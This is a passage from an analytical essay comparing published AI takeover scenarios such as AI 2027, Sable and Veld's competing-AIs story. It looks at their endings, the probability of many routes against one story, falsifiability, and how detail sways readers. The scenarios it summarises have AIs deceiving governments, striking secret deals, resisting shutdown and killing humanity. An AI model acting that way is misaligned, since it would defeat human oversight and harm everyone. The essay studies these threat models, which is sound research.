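where $P(T)$ is the chance of a takeover without a pause and $d$ is the share of people it would kill. If a takeover killed everyone, they should accept a chance of takeover of up to 22.5%. If it killed half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates, they should accept up to 45%. Someone who also valued humanity's long-term future would accept far less, since by Bostrom's calculation even a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth millions of years of delay.

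Yudkowsky and Soares see no conflict between protecting people alive today and protecting the long-term future, because they think holding off on superintelligence is best for both. This follows from their estimate that building it soon would very probably kill everyone. But someone who sees a 30% chance of a takeover, and expects a takeover to kill half of humanity, does face a conflict. On those estimates, building it soon would kill 15% of people in expectation, fewer than would die because of a pause, but it would also carry a 30% chance that humanity loses control forever.

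## How published takeover scenarios end

Some published takeover scenarios end with human extinction, some end with people surviving, and others stop before humanity's fate is settled. A scenario writer has to choose one of these endings, while a forecaster can give extinction a probability, such as 25%.

### Endings in which everyone dies

Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), whose post summarises a podcast interview with the scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo. Most of the writers belong to his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Of its two endings, the authors found the "race" ending more plausible. In that one, an American company carries on despite signs that its AI is misaligned:

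- December 2027: People probably lose their last chance of staying in control.
- 2028: AI-run factories multiply in special economic zones in the United States and China.
- 2029: The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, persuade their governments to replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. The governments think this is a peace deal, but Consensus-1 serves the two AIs.
- Early 2030: Robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to build where people live, and builds around them for about three months.
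- Mid-2030: It finds people too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them in a biological attack. Drones kill the few survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains.

The AI's takeover is complete by about the start of 2028, so people live under its control for more than two years. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people who no longer work receive a luxurious basic income. Anyone judging the takeover in 2029 would have placed it in the best category of outcome. People trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery, but it is only waiting until it can be sure of success.

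Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains the wait in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. He says the AI wants to be extremely confident that its industry can run without people, and it loses little by waiting. He rejects the argument that an AI would hurry because a few more galaxies become unreachable every year, since they are a small fraction of what it could have.

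The same reasoning makes the killing harder to explain. An AI that doesn't mind losing a few galaxies could also accept the delay of moving people out of the way. Lifland agrees that keeping them alive would only slow its industry a bit, and mentions moving everyone to Antarctica as one possibility. He thinks an AI might spare people because it cares about them slightly, or because of acausal trade with aliens who care about humans. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and says many of the scenario's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it, though it is the best-known story of extinction by AI.

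Readers could also disagree about whether the ending is extinction. Consensus-1 keeps the brain scans for study or possible revival, and *AI 2027* says in a footnote that "arguably" only a few people actually died. No living humans remain, so humanity is extinct by the biological definition. In his 2023 estimate, however, Greenblatt didn't count people as dead if an AI preserved their brains and later revived them.

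Laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and all that remains of its animals and plants is stored genomes and some brain scans. According to another footnote, an AI that wanted to preserve Earth could take its materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead. The destruction therefore results from what this AI happens to want.

The AI also engineers human-like creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, that sit in offices and approve of everything it does, which satisfies some of its drives. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise predict that any AI that wants something people provide would find a substitute that provides more of it.

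*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about an AI called Sable in which nobody survives. There is a global pandemic, and Sable eventually becomes superintelligent. It boils the oceans to cool its machines and uses stars for its own purposes. In the story, it might also meet aliens hundreds of millions of years later.

*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from the book's online supplement, describes the ending as Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess about what is physically possible. They call the individual technologies speculative, but are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. Part of the ending needs no exotic technology, since by the earlier calculation of waste heat, the oceans would boil after about 13 doublings of today's energy use. But the guess is only about what an AI could do, and the deaths in the story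 also depend on the AI having no wish to hold back.

A 2026 video by the channel AI in Context retells the Sable story in a simpler form. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the main changes, none of which affects who wins. In the book, Sable has abilities that current models lack, such as reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. The video's Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of today's language models, because the video's makers wanted to show that better versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. They also dropped the book's several waves of pandemic to save time.

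### Endings in which an AI gives up Earth

The other ending of *AI 2027* is called "slowdown". The American company shuts down its misaligned AI and builds one that its overseers can trust. China's AI is still misaligned, and it secretly offers the American AI a deal in which it would give up Earth in return for a share of the resources in space. The American side is stronger, so it gets most of space as well as Earth.

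This Chinese AI doesn't care about people at all and regards the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle. It would let the Americans overthrow China's government in exchange for a few more percent of space. People survive because a stronger AI wants them to and the Chinese AI wants very little on Earth. They become rich and begin to settle the solar system, but a tiny circle of people controls the AIs. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

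Steven Veld explores a harder bargain in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published that January. He makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. Three American companies are now only a month apart, and the misaligned American AI resists being shut down. By the end, it and a misaligned Chinese AI have gained influence over weapons in many countries and threaten war. An aligned American AI negotiates with them, and they divide space beyond Earth as follows:

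| AI | Aligned? | Share of space |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 (Chinese) | No | 50% |
| Agent-4 (originally American) | No | 25% |
| Elara-3 (American) | Yes | 25%, for the United States and its allies |

The two misaligned AIs care little for Earth and leave it alone. Humanity settles other galaxies, but three-quarters of space is closed to it forever. Ord counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so people would still have about five billion.

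The deal is odd because the weaker side gets the larger share. Shortly before the negotiations, the two misaligned AIs had put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. Suppose people would keep everything if they fought and won, and would all die if they lost. With a 90% chance of winning, they should accept the deal only if a quarter of space is worth at least 90% as much to them as all of it. According to Veld, Elara-3 wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war and, like the people it represents, would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything.

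That preference is reasonable, since five billion galaxies may be enough for nearly anything people want. But someone who thinks the future's value is proportional to its resources would say that humanity has permanently lost most of its potential. They would call this ending an existential catastrophe, even though people keep their planet and prosper for ages.

Veld says the deal could also have collapsed, in which case the AIs would have attempted a takeover and started a world war. He followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he has often seen similar things happen in his group's exercises, where participants act out possible futures.

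### Partial survival and open endings

Some people survive in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). As Lifland remembers it, the AI causes a pandemic and protects only the countries that agree to help it. He thinks this strategy might suit an AI that couldn't yet support itself, because it could make deals with the remaining people. An AI that strikes early may therefore have to leave survivors. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI waits until it no longer needs anyone, so it has no practical reason to spare people.

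Christiano's well-known *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control, but leaves open how many would then die. In one, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards anything else. In the other, AI systems that seek influence become part of the economy and government, and after a wave of failures, people can't remove them.

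*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a world in which AI replaces people in one role after another, from work to government and culture. Institutions now have to serve people partly because they need people's labour and cooperation, which they would no longer need in that world. No AI has to seize power, and the catastrophe is the permanent loss of human influence, whether or not people die. Critch and Tsimerman's story about farming begins with a similar process but follows it until people starve.

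In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a long scenario, *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 so that researchers have time to make it safe. The AI Futures Project sees a 5–20% chance that something like this will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

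### What makes the endings differ

The table leaves out *AI 2040*, which is a plan for avoiding a takeover.

| Scenario | Who holds power at the end | What happens to people | Why | How specific the ending is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | One AI that serves two misaligned ones | All die, but brain scans remain | They are in the way of industry | Gives the date and the type of attack |
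| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A small group of people and their AI | They live in comfort | An aligned AI bargains for Earth | Describes the deal without exact shares |
| AI Futures Project, competing AIs | An aligned AI on Earth, misaligned ones in most of space | They live on and settle other galaxies | An aligned AI bargains for Earth | Gives exact shares of space |
| Sable, book and video | One AI | All die | The AI has other uses for everything | The book names speculative technologies |
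| Clymer | A rogue AI | Many die, some survive | The AI can use their help | Gives the type of attack |
| *What failure looks like* | Many AI systems | Left open | People can't correct the systems | Describes only the loss of control |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Institutions that run on AI | Left open | Institutions no longer need people | Describes only the loss of influence |

In the three stories from the AI Futures Project, people's fate depends less on the number of AIs than on whether a powerful one wants people to live. The stories are almost a controlled comparison, because in each, AIs from rival countries make a secret deal and design a joint successor to enforce it. In the race ending, neither AI cares about people, and everyone dies. When the stronger of two AIs is aligned, people keep Earth and most of space. When one of three is aligned and the other two can threaten a terrible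 war, people keep Earth and a quarter of space.

The comparison shows what this group's assumptions imply, but the stories are not independent evidence, because Veld took the idea of a joint successor from *AI 2027*. He tried one ending without a joint successor and another in which the successor protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something real or a lack of imagination.

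If several companies build powerful AI, the outcome depends partly on whether their failures are linked. Suppose each of three companies has a 70% chance of building a misaligned AI. If the results are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is $0.7^3$, or 34%. If the companies all use the same flawed methods and succeed or fail together, that chance stays at 70%. Lifland says he is very uncertain how strong this link would be. But independence also raises the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 70% to 97%.

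Veld thinks an aligned AI would benefit from human support and from telling the truth about itself, while a misaligned one would be free to cause harm and act without permission. The outcome might depend on whether attack or defence is easier, so an aligned AI wouldn't guarantee human survival.

The AIs' goals explain little of the difference between the endings of *AI 2027*. In the race ending, the American AI wants to do impressive research, gain resources and grow. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI wants power, computing and interesting research tasks forever. These goals are nearly the same, and neither includes any concern for people, but the American AI helps kill everyone while the Chinese AI trades away its claim to the planet. A little concern for people could have changed the race ending. Lifland recalls that the authors gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the kind of goal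 they chose.

Some of the differences come from the writers' aims. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to convey the scale of what could be lost, so they continued their story long after the last human death. Christiano, like Kulveit and colleagues, was explaining how people lose control, and could stop once that had happened. *AI 2027* aims to be a plausible forecast, but it includes a second ending partly because a single one might have seemed too confident.

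They also wanted to know what success would require. They tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but couldn't find a politically realistic way for that to happen. In the ending they published, the company has little time and gets lucky, so the happy outcome is weak evidence that a short pause would be enough.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* have revised

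The AI 2027 team moved its forecasts for the arrival of powerful AI later, then mostly back again. When the team published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work was 2028. The title refers to the year the team considered roughly the most likely for AI progress to take off.

They published a slower forecast in December 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, as the article points out, so the headline went too far. The reported dates may also have been Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's. Lifland says the forecast's web page at first showed his own dates, which were later than Kokotajlo's,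 and that journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo moved his median for autonomous coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. These forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

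If every event in the race ending were delayed in the same proportion, counting from April 2025, people would die between early 2031 and late 2032 instead of in mid-2030. This estimate is very rough, and Lifland and his coauthors don't make it themselves. The estimated pace is for AI progress, while the last two years of the story depend on how quickly robots can build factories and how long the AI chooses to wait. Lifland says the team didn't think much about the exact length of that wait.

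The race ending is unchanged on the scenario's website, and everyone still dies in mid-2030. The flaw Kokotajlo admits is in the slowdown ending, where the misaligned AI "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks a real one would probably find some way to resist, and he welcomed Veld's attempt to work out what might happen if it did.

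## Predicting the outcome without predicting the method

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect their story about Sable to come true. In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say that each choice in such a story may seem plausible by itself, but after a few choices the whole path becomes very unlikely. They still stand by the ending because they think many paths lead to it. If they are right, a writer could leave out how people die without weakening the prediction of extinction.

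### Chess and the drive to the airport

The idea is much older than the book. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". A novice would guess the same move for either player, so the belief must be about the final position rather than the moves. That position will probably be one of the many in which Kasparov has won.

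Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, but only if you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get you there.

Scenario writers face the same difficulty as the novice. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, and an editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vinge, explains that if you could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, you could play as well as it does.

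Arbital also explains why this ignorance differs from having no idea what will happen. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something you missed.

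One commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in predicting an outcome without predicting the method. A thermostat set to 20 °C makes a room's temperature predictable, even if nobody can say when the heating will switch on. The commenter added that we can be confident in Kasparov because he has a record of beating ordinary masters. Rogue AIs have no record of takeovers, so confidence in their success has to come from something else, such as their results in other fields.

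Yudkowsky and Soares's book also uses examples that don't involve intelligence. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's introduction, which points out that an ice cube in hot water will melt even though nobody could track its molecules. That prediction is safe because nearly every possible arrangement of the molecules is a melted one. To predict extinction in the same way, one would have to show that nearly every AI capable of a takeover would kill everyone. Counting all the goals an AI could have wouldn't show this, because training doesn't choose goals at random.

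### One story and many routes

Some simple probability explains why a story can be unlikely even if its ending is not. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole story happens is

$$0.8^{10}\approx11\%$$

Now suppose that an AI has five independent routes to power, each with only a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

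$$1-0.8^{5}\approx67\%$$

Finding a weak step in one story therefore doesn't show that people are safe, because the AI might take another route. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to make this point within the Sable story by showing how many options the AI had. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also from the supplement, they say that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but that they had no time or space to write them.

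The 67% depends on the routes being independent, which real ones are not. Better computer security or closer monitoring might block several at once. If all five succeeded or failed together, the chance of a takeover would be 20%, however many routes anyone listed. For a case in between, suppose there is a 50% chance that defences stop every route, and otherwise each has a 40% chance of success. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

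$$0.5\times(1-0.6^{5})\approx46\%$$

Soares makes the broader case in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). "Disjunctive" means that any one of several things is enough. People had told him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a narrow target of catastrophe, and he replied that the narrow target is survival. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%, because many things have to go right:

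- The world has to allow a good outcome, for example by giving a leading developer enough time to make its AI safe.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty far enough in advance.
- The developer has to work well internally. It must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

Soares accepts that these are correlated. He thinks they largely depend on humanity's general competence, which he rates very low, partly because of how the US government handled COVID-19. His high estimate therefore comes more from his opinion of human institutions than from the length of the list.

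Optimists can also list everything that must happen before AI becomes dangerous, give each step a moderate probability or a long delay, and conclude that the danger is a century away. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls this a reasonable answer to the case for AI danger, but finds it hard to choose numbers that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare scenario within a decade.

### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

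Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable, but people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They described an imaginary woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

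The mistake was hard to remove. When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% still chose the wrong one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a rating scale. Doctors made a similar mistake about patients' symptoms.

Forecasts of world events had the same problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people for the probability of an outcome and others for the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the average answers (geometric means).

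| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Students answered the questions about floods. The questions about diplomatic relations went to people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, who gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the shorter one.

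A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another experiment, people judged it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Similarly, readers might find "AI takes over and kills everyone to stop them building a rival" more believable than "AI takes over and kills everyone". The version with the motive is less probable, because the AI might kill everyone for some other reason, and neither version can be more probable than a takeover.

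These results support leaving the mechanism open, since a vivid method would make readers too confident that events will go that way. But Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps as more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Their example of the second kind is the failure of a careful plan. Someone who considers the routes to a takeover one at a time, and finds each far-fetched, may therefore underestimate the total probability of a takeover.

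### Winning and what comes after

The chess argument gives good support to the prediction that a vastly more capable AI would win a struggle for power, but that prediction is less certain than one about a real chess match. A commenter in the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that the world is so much noisier than a chessboard that intelligence might help only on average and over a long time, and so might not decide a single struggle for world domination. An AI could reduce the role of luck by waiting for a good moment, but it couldn't eliminate luck. Even in Go, Yudkowsky had to qualify his analysis of a single match. In 2016, after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had won two games against a top professional, he wrote about superhuman play. He then added a note, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly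 invalidated what he had written.

Even if we were certain who would win, we would not know what would happen to the losers. In chess, the rules define winning and nothing else matters. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". He could not have used Kasparov's skill to predict whether Kasparov would offer Mr. G a rematch. Strong players also don't try to capture every piece, and many games end in checkmate with many of the loser's pieces still on the board because taking them would not have helped.

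A superintelligence would presumably meet the airport prediction's conditions of planning well and knowing its way around, but the prediction also requires knowing its goal, which nobody does. One reader of Soares's 2022 post similarly objected that an AI might do things people don't want without causing human extinction. The reader also complained that Soares treated a rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without even stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered only the complaint about victory. As evidence that an AI would win, he pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, a later program, needed about 72 hours of practice against itself to surpass 2,500 years of human thought about Go.

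Instrumental convergence is the best way to extend the argument. Arbital notes that we may be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals. If we found a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, we could expect an AI with almost any ambitious goal to gather energy and materials. If it also gave people no weight, we could expect them to die, even if we couldn't tell whether heat, hunger or darkness would kill them first.

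This is a legitimate reason to leave the cause of death open, but it assumes that the AI is indifferent. All three causes require an industry that keeps expanding and an AI that does nothing to protect people, so they are not independent. An AI that moved people into well-supplied shelters would block all three. Adding a fourth cause would therefore do little to raise the probability that everyone dies.

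### When survival is the disjunctive outcome

After a takeover, the arithmetic can favour survival. People might live because the AI cared about them slightly, because it still needed their work, or because someone else would reward it for sparing them. For an indifferent AI to kill everyone as a by-product, all such reasons have to fail. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of being enough. If they are independent, the chance that they all fail is

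$$0.8^{5}\approx33\%$$

If the chance of a takeover is 67%, the figure given earlier, the chance of both a takeover and extinction would be about 22%. So Soares could be right that many things must go well to prevent a takeover, but wrong that everyone would probably die after one.

Correlation weakens this argument too. If the five reasons succeeded or failed together, the chance that they all fail would be 80%. Some of them probably are closely linked. An impatient AI, for example, might be unwilling to delay its expansion for people's sake and also care little about a reward from aliens millions of years later. Hostility could override all five reasons at once. Even a reason that is enough on its own has to last, because an AI that needs human workers for only ten years would then lose that reason to keep people alive.

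The result also depends on giving each reason a 20% chance, and Yudkowsky and Soares would put each far lower. At 1% each, the chance that all five fail is 95%, even if they are independent. A list of reasons to hope, like a list of routes to disaster, shows little without evidence for each probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement invites unconvinced readers to write their own detailed story of how everything goes. They say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A story in which a powerful, misaligned AI takes over and puts people in a reserve needn't do either. They could reply that an AI with even that much concern for people would be unrealistically well aligned, since Soares thinks slight concern is almost as hard to achieve as full alignment. But that is a claim about training, and the existence of many routes to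 a takeover doesn't support it.

### Whether the prediction can be tested

A prediction without a mechanism may seem impossible to disprove. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the fullest version of this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should make testable predictions about earlier systems, and that without them it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't require evidence from a murderous superintelligence itself.

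Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining evidence only after the fact. They say neither man anticipated language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, yet both say their theory was always compatible with the results. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the coworker might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone.

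A prediction can be falsifiable even if it leaves the mechanism open. "Kasparov will win" doesn't specify any moves, but a draw would refute it. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. But that test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build one. The same is true of the opposite prediction, that a superintelligence would be safe.

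People can still test the premises beforehand. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth can say where it should appear in next week's sky. Some outcomes can be predicted without predicting the steps before them. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in $10^{18}$. But physicists know the half-life from watching many other atoms of the same kind decay.

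Some premises of the argument for extinction can be tested, including whether trained models give any weight to people's lives and whether they still do in unfamiliar situations. So far, the effects of good training have carried over to new situations in some experiments but not in others. Barnett and colleagues argue that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and antisemitism, looks human rather than alien. Humanlike motives would be some reason to doubt that an AI would be completely indifferent to people, though humans have also committed genocide.

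Treating friendly behaviour as weak evidence and harmful behaviour as strong evidence can be consistent. Suppose a model with alien motives would act friendly in 95% of tests, and a model that really cared about people in 99%. One friendly result would hardly change the odds between alien motives and real concern, while one harmful result would multiply the odds of alien motives by five. But a hundred friendly results, if independent, would multiply the odds of real concern by about 60. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that the results aren't independent, because the same training produced them all. That is a fair reason to discount millions of ordinary conversations, but a weaker reason to discount tests that differ greatly from the training.

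The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore strongest against people who are nearly certain of extinction but won't say what would change their minds. They could answer it by naming in advance a result that would, such as a model that keeps protecting people, at a small loss to its own goals, in situations very unlike its training and with no sign that anyone is watching.

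## What a detailed ending adds and what it risks

A scenario writer who thinks that many paths lead to extinction could stop where the AI wins and state that everyone dies. Kokotajlo and his coauthors didn't do this in *AI 2027*. They admit that they can only guess at the strategies of AIs that outdo the best humans. But they say that "much of the value of our project would be lost" if they claimed only that the AI would be smart enough to find a way to win.

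### What writers and critics learn

Scott Alexander and his coauthors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They say that having to choose actual events gave them a much better sense of the strategic situation. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander lists the opinions he changed along the way. For example, he came to expect that AI will scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism.

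Detail also gives other people something to correct. Forecasters could later compare *AI 2027* with real progress only because it gives dates. It also states its assumptions, which allowed Veld to change two of them in a scenario for the AI Futures Project and follow the consequences.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people with a biological attack in 2030, when it has no rival left. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal response, the researcher Max Harms doubts that a lone superintelligence would need such a weapon. Harms argues that it could kill people with ordinary robots where necessary, or put them through "hyperdomestication", an extreme form of taming. A vaguer ending would have avoided this criticism.

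The objection seems right. A secret attack makes most sense for someone who fears resistance, and by 2030 the AI in the story has nobody to fear. The attack might still be the quickest method, but the scenario includes no argument for that. The objection also affects whether humanity survives, because domesticated people are alive, at least until their descendants are too different to count as human. If the story had included only the statement that the AI "disposed of" humanity, readers might not have noticed that the AI could choose between killing people and keeping them.

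Critch and Tsimerman have a political reason for including detail. When scientists warn of extinction, many people ask "But how?", and Critch and Tsimerman offer their stories as answers. They also want the possibility to be common knowledge. Even if everyone privately finds such scenarios plausible, raising them in a policy debate may seem "fantastical or aberrant", and a published story makes them easier to raise.

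### Four levels of detail

A writer can describe an ending at four levels of detail: the outcome alone, the class of cause, the sequence of events, or the technical method. The table describes one ending at the first three levels. It uses the earlier figures for industrial expansion and assumes the AI starts with all of today's energy use and doubles it every year.

| Level | The same ending at that level |
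|---|---|
| Outcome | AI systems take over, and within 20 years no living humans remain. |
| Class of cause | People die of hunger and heat as AI-run industry spreads across the Earth. |
| Sequence of events | For the first few years, people work for the AI and live well. In the ninth year, its solar panels cover the last farmland, and most people starve. It then turns to nuclear power, and by year 11 its waste heat has made large areas too hot for humans. The last survivors live in cooled shelters until they run out of spare parts, around year 15. |

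The fourth level would add instructions for making whatever kills people.

Writing out the full sequence reveals a problem that is hard to see in the shorter versions. If the number of robots also doubles every year, they would match the human workforce after nine to ten years, about a year after the farms are gone. An AI that still needed some human workers would have to leave them farmland for longer, or build robots faster than it builds power stations. Either change to the scenario would be small, but the same check could have revealed a problem that no change could fix.

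Each level is also less probable than the one above it. Greenblatt, for instance, put extinction given a takeover at 25% and extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. If the exact sequence in the table has a 1% chance, proving it impossible lowers the 25% by at most one percentage point, unless the flaw affects other sequences too. Learning that farms would last until year 12 would change almost nothing, while learning that the AI would always need human workers would rule out nearly every version of the ending.

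### How detail changes what readers believe

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to expect the result they had imagined. But the event has to be easy to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who pictured vague, unfamiliar symptoms rated the disease as less likely than students who hadn't imagined it. A famine is easier to picture than machines that take the planet apart, so exotic detail could make readers more sceptical.

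Listing the ways something could happen also raises people's estimates of how likely it is, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 by asking students what share of deaths came from natural causes. The students said 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true share was over 90%, so unpacking made their estimates more accurate, though it made their estimates for unnatural causes less accurate. A list of ways AI could kill everyone would therefore probably raise readers' estimates of that risk, whether they started too low or too high.

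Warnings about AI have some of the same effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. These people rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw no news items. The items didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms such as bias and job losses, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe throughout.

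Vividness also seems to increase readers' concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics, and vividness accounted for the difference in a statistical analysis. The difference was small, and the study didn't include extinction. An ending that says only "everyone dies" is more like the statistical stories, so a writer who wanted the same effect would have to follow particular people until they die.

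Arguments can also backfire. The research group AI Impacts polled about 570 people for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven texts (ten arguments and a control), and then estimated it again. In the first of the four polls, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, probably because the polls sometimes included counterarguments.

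The Harvard audience heard counterarguments and still became more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered objections for about 35. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had previously heard little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. But the study had no control group, Soares coauthored it, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree.

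Belief may not lead to action, either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly chose the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk ranked last among six themes. The test only compared messages with one another, so those ranked last may still have some effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest, without having tested it, that people dismiss *AI 2027* because they have a poor grasp of exponential growth and the story "feels" unrealistic to them.

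None of these studies compared a warning that describes the end in detail with one that only says it would happen, and none showed whether such detail makes people trust the messenger more or less. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, measured 19 outcomes, but not trust in the source. So persuasiveness isn't yet a sound reason to include or leave out a detailed ending.

### One doubtful detail

Readers may reject a whole scenario because they doubt one detail. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a realistic story would seem less believable than a simplified one. Someone describing today's world to people in 1925 would have had to explain social media, globalization and obesity to listeners, most of whom had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore chose a story that was "more plausible, and thus less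 realistic".

*AI 2027* makes a similar choice. Its team think a superintelligence might be able to talk a person into almost anything, but they left this out because such claims make readers sceptical. The AI in the story wins people over through ordinary lobbying and office politics. The team add that the story would still make sense if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is a good way to handle a doubtful detail, because readers who reject the stronger claim can still accept the story.

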